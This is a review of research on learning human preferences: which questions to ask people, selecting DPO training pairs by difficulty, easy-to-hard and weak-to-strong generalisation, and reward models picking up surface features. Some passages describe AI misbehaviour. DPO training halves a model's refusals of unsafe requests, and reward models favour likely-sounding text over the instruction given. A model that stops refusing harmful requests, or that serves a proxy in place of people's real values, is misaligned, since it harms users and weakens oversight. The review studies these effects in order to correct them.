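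Bıyık and colleagues tested their method with 15 people on two simulations, a self-driving car and a robot tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot reaching past obstacles. Participants answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by information and 15 by volume removal. After each question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale. They found the information questions significantly easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulations, they were also significantly less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart. At the end of the simulations, participants compared the behaviour that each method had learned and preferred the one learned from the information questions.

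Volume removal is a weak baseline because it tends to offer people nearly identical options. With simulated users, the information questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, although the program learned faster with the information questions than with volume removal. The participants ranked the features beforehand to help them answer consistently, so the study provides little evidence about people who are still working out what they want.

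Datasets of obvious judgements contain questions that are easy to answer, but nearly everyone agrees on them, so a learner that knows roughly what people are like can already predict the answers and gains nothing from asking. Other questions are easy for the person but hard to predict. Someone who wants the office at 23 degrees will say so at once, even though half of their colleagues would say 19. Likewise, one kidney pair split participants almost evenly, although most of them had a steady preference.

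A developer who removes every item on which annotators disagree also removes questions that each person answers consistently but differently from others. It would make more sense to ask each annotator twice and remove the items on which people contradict themselves. The remaining answers would show how individuals weigh their values, but the developer would still have to decide what a single model should do when they disagree.

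### When only a close question will do

Sometimes no lopsided question can provide the answer. Suppose a user's true rate is 1.6, so a point of honesty is worth 1.6 points of benefit to them. A researcher wants to know whether the user would give up two points of honesty for three of benefit, which depends on whether their rate is above 1.5. To show that the rate is above 1.5, the researcher needs the user to refuse an offer of at least 1.5 points of benefit per point of honesty, but the user will refuse only offers below 1.6. The researcher therefore has to ask about an offer between 1.5 and 1.6, such as 31 points of benefit for 20 of honesty.

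The table suggests that raising the stakes can make such a question easy. With a weight of 1 on benefit and 1.6 on honesty, the 3-for-2 trade has a margin of 3 − 3.2 = −0.2, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the user will accept it 45% of the time. Multiplying both sides by ten changes the margin to −2 and the predicted acceptance rate to 12%. The exchange rate is the same, but the user now gives the answer that matches their weights 88% of the time instead of 55%.

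In Shubatt and Yang's formula, multiplying both sides by ten also multiplies the differences on each feature by ten, so the ratio stays at 0.03 and the user would still accept 45% of the time. It is doubtful that people behave like this. Shubatt and Yang assume it in their model, so the model's general success is only indirect evidence for it.

Swait and Adamowicz suggest that some improvement may come from people putting more effort into choices with more at stake, such as a main course compared with a brand of cola. But people often respond to the kind of thing at stake and hardly notice the amount, so even a tenfold increase may have little effect.

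To test this directly, researchers could give the same people both versions and check whether their answers became more consistent. They could also ask people to rate how difficult each choice was, as the survey in *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* did.

Many real trade-offs can't be made easier to judge by scaling up the stakes. A kidney that would add 25 years to one patient's life or 20 to another's can't add 250 or 200. And a lie ten times as serious may be a different kind of act, in which case people's judgements about it wouldn't carry over to the smaller lie.

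If Shubatt and Yang are right, there is also a limit on what any set of easy answers can prove. Suppose the person choosing an office values a short commute at 100 points, the lower cost at 60, the extra space at 30 and a gym at 10. They preferred the short commute and extra space to the gym and low cost, by 130 to 70. Dividing the difference of 60 by the total of 200 gives a ratio of 0.30. They also preferred the low cost to the gym and extra space, by 60 to 40, which has a ratio of 0.20. Together, these answers imply that they prefer the short commute to the gym. But that comparison has a ratio of 90/110, or 0.82, so it was easier than either of the two that implied it.

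This holds whatever the numbers are. When we add up answers to reach a new ranking, the differences in overall value add up in full, while some of the differences on individual features cancel out. The new pair's ratio therefore can't be lower than the lowest ratio among the questions. So at least one of the questions must be at least as hard as the pair it helps to settle, however many values are involved.

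A researcher can get round this only by using how often people choose each option, as well as which one they prefer. That requires questions people sometimes get wrong and an accurate formula for those mistakes.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting is a standard method in decision analysis for getting weights from questions about large changes. The analyst asks the person to imagine an office with the worst level of every feature: a 50-minute commute, no gym, 200 square metres and a price of €12,000. Then the analyst asks which feature they would most like to change from its worst level to its best. If the person picks the commute, that change, or swing, gets 100 points. The person then rates the other swings against it, perhaps giving 60 to cutting the price to €5,000, 30 to the extra space and 10 to the gym. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

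The first step consists of pairwise comparisons between a large gain on one value and a large gain on another, with everything else equal. These comparisons are useful because each involves a real conflict but only two features. The ranking they produce still leaves many trade-offs open, so the analyst also needs the points. These are judgements of how strongly people prefer one gain to another, which people find difficult to express in numbers.

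A weight from this procedure applies only to the swing it was set for. If the most expensive office cost €8,500 instead of €12,000, the possible saving would fall from €7,000 to €3,500. For someone who values every euro equally, the points for cost should fall from 60 to 30. Keeping them at 60 would double the value of each euro without the person meaning to. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.

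This resembles the way people value "a forest" without much regard to its size. Swing weighting is meant to prevent this by stating the worst and best levels, but people can read the levels and still answer a question about how much money matters in general. An analyst can check by asking for a direct choice. The original points imply that the person values a €3,500 saving and the extra 200 square metres about equally, so someone who finds the choice between them obvious has probably given the wrong points to one of them.

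### Adapting the questions to moral preferences

In active learning, a program uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Bıyık and colleagues' method, which does this, assumes that the earlier answers are a good guide to the person's current weights. That assumption is less safe for moral judgements than for preferences about the speed of a robot arm.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared three ways of choosing questions, using simulated people. Most of these people had a fixed weight for each of 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. One program picked questions by the same information measure that Bıyık and colleagues used, another picked the two options it currently rated most nearly equal, and a third picked at random. The researchers then checked how well each program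 predicted 1,000 further choices.

With stable preferences, both active programs beat random questions. The researchers then had the simulated people change their weights partway through, for instance by dropping every feature except the most important one. With five features, the information program recovered well. When people dropped all but the top feature after ten questions, the program was beating random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active programs did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse, because they had used their early questions to narrow down weights the person no longer held.

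Surprisingly, the effect of noise depended on its source. When simulated people had fixed weights but made mistakes comparing the totals, the information program kept its lead even at high levels of noise, but active learning lost nearly all of its advantage when the weights themselves varied from question to question.

People's answers are probably noisy both because they make mistakes in comparing totals and because their weights shift. Participants in the kidney studies wavered on near-ties, which fits the first explanation, but their weights may also have changed between days. Anyone planning to use active learning would need to know which source of noise is larger.

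The programs also did worse when they used the wrong model of how people decide. Keswani and colleagues simulated people who used if-then rules, people for whom one feature changed the importance of another, and people who considered features the program couldn't see. The less these simulated people fit the program's additive model, the less it helped to choose questions cleverly. A program that assumes fixed weights chooses questions that best distinguish one set of fixed weights from another, so it may never ask a question that would show the weights aren't fixed.

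These results come from simulations, and nobody in the study answered a real moral question. Keswani and colleagues suggest remedies such as ignoring the first few answers or giving more weight to recent ones. These help if people's answers become more stable as they get used to the task. But if someone gets tired and starts deciding by a single feature, their recent answers are less reliable than their earlier ones.

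## Training language models on easy preference pairs only

Several teams have removed the hard pairs from existing preference datasets and compared models trained on the remaining pairs with models trained on the full datasets. Their results conflict, partly because they measured difficulty in different ways. Most of the teams used direct preference optimisation (DPO), and some of their findings may be due to how DPO works.

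### How DPO learns from a pair

DPO gives every answer an implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the answer has become since training began:

implicit reward = β × log(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

The implicit reward gap is the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. It serves as the margin in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the penalty on a pair, called its loss, is

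loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−gap)))

Suppose β is 0.1 and the model initially gives each of two answers 10% of the time. If training raises the preferred answer to 20% and lowers the rejected one to 5%, the gap grows from 0 to 0.14 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

### Keeping the easiest half

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a preference pair's difficulty by how late in training a model learns to tell the two answers apart. They tracked 300 test pairs through 40 training runs, using four models and ten samples of training data for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time, which suggests that a pair's difficulty is not just due to chance in one run.

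Checking every pair after every training step takes a lot of compute, so Gao and colleagues used a substitute that takes less. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and recorded each model's loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged the results. This validation loss correlated with the original measure at about 0.93. By this measure, a pair is hard if training on other pairs doesn't help a model predict its label.

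They then trained models on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a standard dataset of general requests. The table compares these models with ones trained by ordinary DPO on the whole dataset. In AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Test | Mistral-7B, all pairs | Mistral-7B, easiest half | Llama-3-8B, all pairs | Llama-3-8B, easiest half |
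| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| The same, adjusted for answer length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
| GSM8K | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

Gao and colleagues report that training on easy pairs improved results on AlpacaEval 2 by 9–16 percentage points. Some of this improvement may come from tuning, because they tuned their own method but took the ordinary DPO results from earlier work. They also ran a fairer comparison, using the learning rate that suited ordinary DPO for both methods, and training on easy pairs still did better for all four models and on both datasets. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

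Wrong labels don't seem to be the main reason performance drops when training reaches the hard pairs. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, performance still dropped at that point. This shows that most of the labels weren't wrong, but a harmful minority could have been. If 30% were wrong, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. A more selective test reversed only the labels that a separate reward model disagreed with, and it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by less than one point. Some of the very hardest pairs are certainly mislabelled. In one of them, the prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip, and the label favours an answer that goes on to praise the fjords and glaciers over one that just adds the punctuation.

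Gao and colleagues think instead that hard pairs are too hard for a small model to learn. In a second dataset, the easiest pairs set a plain answer against one full of giggling and baby talk, while moderately difficult pairs involved long sums or translation from Japanese into Filipino. The best share of that dataset to train on rose with model size, from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. If the trend continues, there may be little reason to discard hard pairs when training the much larger models that AI companies now sell, but none of these studies tested a model of that size.

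The fall in Mistral's maths score is a drawback of the method. Gao and colleagues attribute it partly to formatting, because the model often gave the right answer in a chatty style that the test didn't accept. They also attribute it partly to the removal of maths questions along with the hard pairs. Training on the easiest 60% of pairs instead of 50% brought the score back to 28.6%.

### Close pairs and likelihood displacement

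*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different measure of difficulty. UltraFeedback includes a language model's rating of each answer, and the paper classes a pair as hard if the two ratings are close. In one of the easiest pairs, the user asks how many days a cat's egg takes to hatch. The preferred answer explains that cats don't lay eggs, and the rejected one gives two to three weeks. In one of the hardest, both answers put the word "infuse" into the same sentence and differ only in whether ideas go "into" or "to" a brainstorming session.

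Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO separately on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels. Training on pairs whose two responses had closer ratings produced worse models. They suspected that the cause was a known side effect of DPO, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls likelihood displacement.

The loss in DPO depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely. In the example above, suppose training lowers the preferred answer from 10% to 5% and the rejected one from 10% to 1%. The gap is then 0.16 and the loss is 0.62, slightly lower than when the preferred answer's probability doubled. The 14 percentage points the two answers lost must go to other answers, which may be better or worse than either.

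Razin and colleagues produced this effect with single words by training small models to prefer "No" to "Never" in reply to a statement. In one model, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, while "Yes" became much more likely. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and training on a pair pushes the model in the direction given by subtracting the rejected word's numbers from the preferred word's. When the words are similar, most of what they share cancels out. As a rough picture, if "Never" is an emphatic "No", moving from "Never" towards "No" is a move towards being less negative, and "Yes" lies further in that direction.

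The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues trained two models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers each model wrote itself. Because the models already refused most of the time, both answers were refusals for over 70% of the requests. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of the unsafe requests, down from 74.4%, even though the labels favoured the refusal whenever only one of the two answers refused.

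Razin and colleagues scored each preference pair by how similar the model's internal representations of its two answers were, then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Refusals increased, and by more than when they kept all the pairs and added a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer. This is good evidence for training on clearly different answers when the aim is to make a model refuse.

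It is less clear that displacement explains why close pairs make a chatbot's answers worse. Razin and colleagues point out that displacement is often harmless in general training, because the probability can shift to answers just as good as the preferred one. When Pang and colleagues used the similarity score to filter UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate fell from 9.4% with no filtering to 8.1% with 90% of the pairs kept and 6.2% with half kept. If displacement were the main problem, removing the pairs most responsible for it should have helped.

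Displacement may be more harmful in mathematics, where only a few answers are correct (*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, 2026). It may also have causes other than similar answers. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to a few outlying tokens (words or parts of words) whose probability drops sharply.

### Imitating the preferred answer

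Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the clear pairs and then trains the model to imitate the preferred answer in each close pair. Imitation directly raises the probability of the preferred answer and ignores the rejected one, so it avoids displacement. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on AlpacaEval 2, with a newer judge than the earlier study used.

| Training on UltraFeedback | Length-adjusted win rate | Win rate |
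| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on the easiest half, by validation loss | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| MixDPO, imitating 7,387 close pairs | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| MixDPO, imitating 18,653 close pairs | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| MixDPO, imitating 30,653 close pairs | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| Imitation of every preferred answer | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Imitation helped only when it was used on a small share of the pairs. When about half of the dataset was treated as close, the model won less often than it had before any preference training. MixDPO also won fewer comparisons than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% versus 20.4%).

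The fairest test of the close pairs compared three models that had the same DPO training on clear pairs. The first got no further training, the second continued with DPO on the close pairs, and the third was trained to imitate the preferred answers in the close pairs. Imitation notably improved the length-adjusted win rate but had little effect on the ordinary one. Pang and colleagues think imitation counteracts the tendency of preference training to make answers too long.

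Imitation ignores the rejected answer, so the benefit in this experiment must come from the preferred answers as examples of decent writing. The rejected answers had nearly the same ratings and might have worked just as well. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model can learn anything about preferences from close judgements, such as the judgement that "into" is better than "to".

The table also includes a partial replication of Gao and colleagues' result. Training on the easiest half nearly doubled the ordinary win rate but slightly lowered the length-adjusted one, so much of the gain may have come from longer answers. Gao and colleagues had warned that their method favours length, although it won on both measures in their own tests. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version of the model already trained to follow instructions, Pang and colleagues got a win rate of 1.1% from the easy-half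 method and 20.3% from ordinary DPO. Such a low win rate may reflect poor settings, but it does show that the method is not reliable.

### Choosing the hardest pairs instead

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (August 2025), Qi, Xu and Jin proposed the opposite policy of keeping the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps. They calculated the gaps with a model that had already completed preference training, and used the selected pairs to train a different model.

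They argue that small gaps produce large updates, because a model learns very little from a pair it already ranks confidently and correctly.

The argument assumes that gaps are never negative, but the method ranks pairs by signed gap, so the most negative come first. In these pairs, the model that calculates the gaps favours the answer that the label rejects. If at least a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the method selects only pairs of this kind. Some of them may correct the model's mistakes, but others may be mislabelled.

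Qi and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including SHP, which records human choices. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for models trained with DPO.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | Easiest 10%, by Gao and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
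| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

The smallest-gap pairs beat a random tenth on every dataset, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. These differences are no larger than the benchmark's standard error, which Pang and colleagues report as 1.3 points for an unadjusted win rate of about 17%. Winning on all four datasets makes luck a less likely explanation, but the effect is much smaller than the one Gao and colleagues reported.

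Qi and colleagues also trained separate reward models and measured how often they scored the better of two answers higher. Training on the smallest-gap tenth of Skywork gave 75.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 78.1% for the whole dataset. On reasoning questions, however, accuracy was only 61%, against 84% for the whole dataset, so discarding easy pairs can also damage reasoning.

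### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues' validation loss and Qi and colleagues' reward gap are almost the same measure, because the loss on a pair falls as its gap grows. Gao and colleagues kept the half of the pairs with the lowest losses, while Qi and colleagues kept the tenth with the smallest gaps, and therefore the highest losses.

An important difference is which model measured how hard each pair was. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the other half of the same dataset, starting from the model they wanted to improve, so a high loss meant that this model couldn't learn to predict the label from similar examples. Qi and colleagues used a separate model with its own training history, so the model they were training may have been able to learn the pairs that were hard for the separate one.

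The comparison between the two methods was also uneven. Qi and colleagues used only 10% of the data when they tested Gao and colleagues' method, although Gao and colleagues had used 50% and had warned that keeping only the very simplest pairs works badly. A fair comparison would use the share of the data that works best for each method, and the same starting model and judge for both.

Pang and colleagues' measure, the gap between two answers' ratings, may differ from both. They report that this gap is clearly correlated with validation loss, but Gao and colleagues found that the ratings of easy and hard pairs overlapped too much to be a good guide to difficulty. A long sum with one right and one wrong answer would have a wide rating gap but could still have a high loss. Two good answers that differ only by a preposition would have a narrow gap, whatever their loss.

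*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of measure. It scores each pair by the size of the margin that a separate reward model gives it, minus the size of the implicit reward gap in the language model being trained. The highest scores go to pairs that the reward model separates clearly but the language model can't yet separate. The pair about cats and eggs gets a low score if the language model already separates it, and the pair about the preposition also gets a low score because there is little to learn from it. In the paper's tests, training on the 40% of pairs with the highest scores worked better than selecting by either margin alone.

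This reconciliation doesn't fit the results of Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), who selected pairs with large margins on both measures in *Less is More*. Using a tenth of UltraFeedback, they beat training on the whole dataset by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. They calculated their implicit gaps after giving a small model some preference training. The timing may matter because a small gap before training can mean that a model has something left to learn, while a small gap afterwards can mean that training on similar pairs didn't help. But timing doesn't explain Qi and colleagues' result, since the model they used to measure gaps had also finished its preference training.

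Whether to select clear pairs or uncertain ones remains unsettled. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists both as established strategies. *DA-DPO* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, keeps all the pairs but weights them differently, because ordinary DPO can overfit the easy ones.

### What the win rates leave out

None of these studies was designed to test conflicts between values. AlpacaEval 2 consists of 805 general requests, and its win rate averages a language model judge's verdicts on overall quality. A model could double its win rate by explaining things more clearly, without changing how it weighs honesty against kindness. "Easy" also means something different in these studies, since none of them measured agreement by asking people the same question repeatedly.

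Both ways of removing hard pairs could also remove trade-offs. If one answer is more honest and the other kinder, a judge may give them similar overall ratings, so the pair would count as close. If people settle such conflicts differently from case to case, models trained on the other half of the data will predict the labels badly, giving these pairs a high validation loss. A developer who filters by either measure could end up with a model that writes better but was trained on fewer conflicts between values.

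The refusal experiment comes closest to a question about values, and it is encouraging that training on pairs of clearly different answers worked. But Razin and colleagues trained the models only to refuse unsafe requests, not to stay helpful, so a model that refused every request, even harmless ones, would have got a perfect score.

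## Whether trained models carry easy judgements over to hard cases

Researchers can test whether a model carries easy judgements over to hard cases by training it only on easy cases and then marking its answers to hard ones. Marking requires known answers, so most such experiments have used mathematics, science and programming instead of moral dilemmas.

### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in mathematics in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, training models on worked solutions to problems at levels 1–3 and testing them on all five levels. Some models were generators, which write solutions, and others were evaluators, which score them. The best evaluators judged each step of a solution as well as its final answer.

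The evaluators helped on hard problems even though they were trained only on easy ones. Sun and colleagues had a generator write many solutions to each problem, then took a vote on the answer that gave more weight to solutions the evaluator scored highly. The weighted vote beat a simple majority vote, by a larger margin on harder problems. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a model with 34 billion parameters got 52.5% of a 500-problem test right. The best result for a model of that size trained on easy problems was 46.0% with 256 solutions and a simple majority vote.

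The same approach worked in programming. An evaluator trained on introductory exercises raised the share of interview-level questions solved from 3.3% to 10.7% by picking the best of 16 programs for each question. Learning from obvious comparisons would require a similar step from easy cases to hard ones.

Another of the paper's results is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues used an evaluator as the reward model for a smaller generator, whose overall score rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. Nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems, where the score rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, which is three more problems out of 262. The researchers also chose the best version of the generator by testing on a separate set of problems from all five levels, so the choice depended partly on known answers to hard problems.

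In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) sorted questions by seven measures of difficulty, six of them based on human standards such as school grade. They found that models trained on easy questions often did as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They concluded that collecting easy data can be better even for someone who cares only about hard questions, because hard data costs more to label and contains more mistakes.

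A larger study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), challenged that conclusion. Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from public results for more than 4,000 language models on each dataset. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which is the Bradley–Terry model applied to contests between language models and questions. A language model wins by answering correctly, and a question that many strong models get wrong receives a high difficulty score. They then divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven language models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

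Training on one group helped mostly with groups of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty widened. Sometimes the trained model did worse than before training. On one set of science questions, training on any group made almost no difference to the others. On a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest group made a model worse at the easy puzzles. Larger models scored higher overall but showed the same pattern.

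The two studies' results may differ partly because they made different comparisons. Hase and colleagues compared models trained on easy questions with models trained on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues compared each model with itself before training. A model with little to gain from any further training would look successful by the first comparison and unsuccessful by the second. Kordi and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, and some of their groups were small (about 76 questions in the smallest dataset), so their models may have had little to gain.

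Kordi and colleagues also found that what is difficult for people differs from what is difficult for models. The number of steps in the solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one mathematics dataset, but −0.08 in another. School grade barely predicted difficulty for models. A set of questions that people call easy may therefore include many that are hard for models, and Kordi and colleagues think this could explain why earlier studies found such good transfer.

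This is mildly encouraging for obvious value judgements. The dataset consists of comparisons that people agree on, so some of them might be obvious to people but difficult for a model. However, none of these studies tested that, and all of them used questions with correct answers.

### Learning preferences from a weaker judge

Experiments on preferences have mostly asked a slightly different question, which is whether a capable model can learn from a judge less capable than itself. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise AI systems whose work they can't fully check. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The small model learned a task from correct labels and then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a larger model trained on those labels. They measured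 success by

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

where the ceiling is the score of the larger model when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for confident predictions, which allowed its answers to differ from the supervisor's. Their explanation is that the stronger model can already do the task well, so the labels only have to indicate which task to perform. But transfer was particularly poor for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, and none of the methods they tried came close to closing the gap there.

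Burns and colleagues study models trained on labels from a weak supervisor, which labels every case but gets some wrong. They treat training on obvious comparisons, where the labels are mostly correct but the hard cases are missing, as a related problem. One of their warnings applies to both. A large model may find it difficult to imitate a small model's peculiar mistakes, so it learns the task instead. Human mistakes are different because the text that language models train on is full of them. If raters reliably prefer confident answers, a capable model could learn to predict that preference very well.

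In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether preferences learned this way carry over to new data. They used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The datasets in each group differ in their prompts, answer styles and judges. Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of one dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They then tested the larger model on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from the other two datasets in the group, which neither model had seen.

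The table shows the share of pairs that Llama models ranked correctly when trained on data from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements. The small model has about 1 billion parameters and the large one 8 billion.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small, original HelpSteer3 labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
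| Large, small model's labels, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large, original labels from the test dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

On HelpSteer3, the large model did slightly better than the small model whose labels it was trained on. On Anthropic Helpful, which also records people's views about helpfulness, it was right only 54.4% of the time, where chance is 50%. A large model trained on the better, original HelpSteer3 labels still scored only 61.0%, more than 11 points below one trained on Anthropic Helpful.

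Le and colleagues calculated the same gap for every combination of datasets and for a second family of models. On average, a student trained in the ordinary way fell 6.4 points short of a model trained on the test dataset's own labels. The shortfall would still have been 5.2 points if the student had learned from the original labels instead of the small teacher model's, so the teacher's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2 points. Clean labels, which easy comparisons are expected to provide, would therefore have removed less than a fifth of the shortfall in these experiments.

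The researchers suspect that training makes a model rely less on broadly useful concepts it already had and more on peculiarities of the training data. Their remedy, anchoring, penalises the model when its internal representation of an answer moves far from what it was before training. This cut the part of the shortfall due to the small model's labels from 1.2 points to 0.2. Stopping training earlier also helped, though usually less. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to stop early, which is that a student trained for too long fits its supervisor's errors. It also finds that a student's performance depends on how accurate the supervisor is and how well the supervisor's probabilities match reality.

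Anchoring didn't always work. Among Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the anchored large model ranked 56.8% of the Anthropic Helpful pairs correctly, compared with 59.4% for the small model. Even a large model trained on the original labels ranked only 58.4% correctly.

These failures may arise because the datasets reflect different standards of helpfulness, in which case a model can't match them all. HelpSteer3's preferred answers average 389 tokens, while Anthropic Helpful's average 56. The people who judged one dataset might well have ranked some of the other's pairs the opposite way. Le and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in several ways at once and that they can't say how much each difference matters. They also didn't sort pairs by difficulty, so the study shows that preferences can transfer badly between collections of ordinary pairs, but not how much better or worse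 they would transfer from a collection of obvious pairs.

A good reward model also has to change its ranking when the situation changes. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this in *RMGAP* with 1,097 sets of four answers that differed in style. For each answer, they wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. For example, a terse legal definition of armed robbery suits someone who asks for a precise one, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the right answer 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

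The prompts made the relevant preference explicit, and it concerned only style. A model that often misses such a clear signal may also miss subtler ones, such as a reason for honesty to matter less at a deathbed than in a job reference. Zhou and Li also found that models trained with DPO did worse than models trained specifically as reward models. In one model family, the DPO model scored 31% and the reward model 39%.

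### When a value and a surface feature coincide

In many obvious comparisons, one answer is better in every way. Selecting pairs for agreement can produce this pattern where it didn't exist before.

Suppose one answer in each pair is more truthful by one point, and one answer is more polished by one point. In half of the pairs, these are the same answer. If people give truth a weight of 2 and polish a weight of 1, the more truthful answer has a margin of 3 when it is also more polished, and 1 when it isn't. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that people will choose the more truthful answer 95% of the time in the first case and 73% in the second.

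A developer who keeps only pairs with at least 90% agreement will discard every pair in which truth and polish conflict. In the remaining pairs, the truthful answer is always the polished one, so a model that scores answers only on polish will predict every label correctly. The people who supplied the judgements cared twice as much about truth as about polish, but the filtered data contains no evidence of this.

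In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested a proposal very similar to learning from obvious comparisons, which is to train only on examples that developers can judge with confidence. They trained reward models on one kind of data to judge which of two answers followed an instruction better, then tested them on another kind, using 69 combinations of training and test data.

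Reward models initially appeared to generalise very well. One trained on Python programming had about 84% accuracy on American history, and one trained on easy visual puzzles had about 75% accuracy on much harder ones.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote test pairs in which following the instruction conflicted with something that usually accompanies it. One prompt asks for an animal that barks and tells the responder not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. The reward model tended to prefer the answer in capitals. It also preferred accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones, and answers that repeated common human misconceptions. It had apparently learned to favour text a person might write, which had matched the right answer in most of its training examples.

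Across all the tests, the reward model picked the right answer 66% of the time on average, and it picked the answer that was more predictable under the original language model 70% of the time. Its choices therefore fitted "prefer likely-sounding text" slightly better than the rule it was supposed to learn, "prefer the answer that follows the instruction".

It isn't clear why this happened. If the model had simply picked up a coincidence in its training data, the bias should have been strongest where predictable text and correct answers coincided most often, but Clymer and colleagues found only a weak relationship. They suggest that models may be more sensitive to whatever was common in the text they were first trained on. Larger models did better on the ordinary tests but, on average, no better on the tests designed to separate the two rules. These were Llama models from 2023, so the percentages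 are dated, though the testing method is still useful.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to moral values. In its example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, and by chance all of these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that had learned what the patient values would recommend any doctor who explains things well, but one that had learned the coincidental pattern would recommend family doctors.

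In one test, a language model sees a series of choices by one user, who always prefers the option that combines a particular value with a particular surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harm but uses informal language or one that promotes justice but uses formal language. If it predicts the tool that avoids harm, it has followed the value rather than the surface feature.

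Ashkinaze and colleagues drew the values from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and from Schwartz's basic values. They chose 20 pairs of surface features that people had rated as matters of taste. They put the choices in realistic settings such as healthcare, finance and law, which gave 12,000 test questions for each model.

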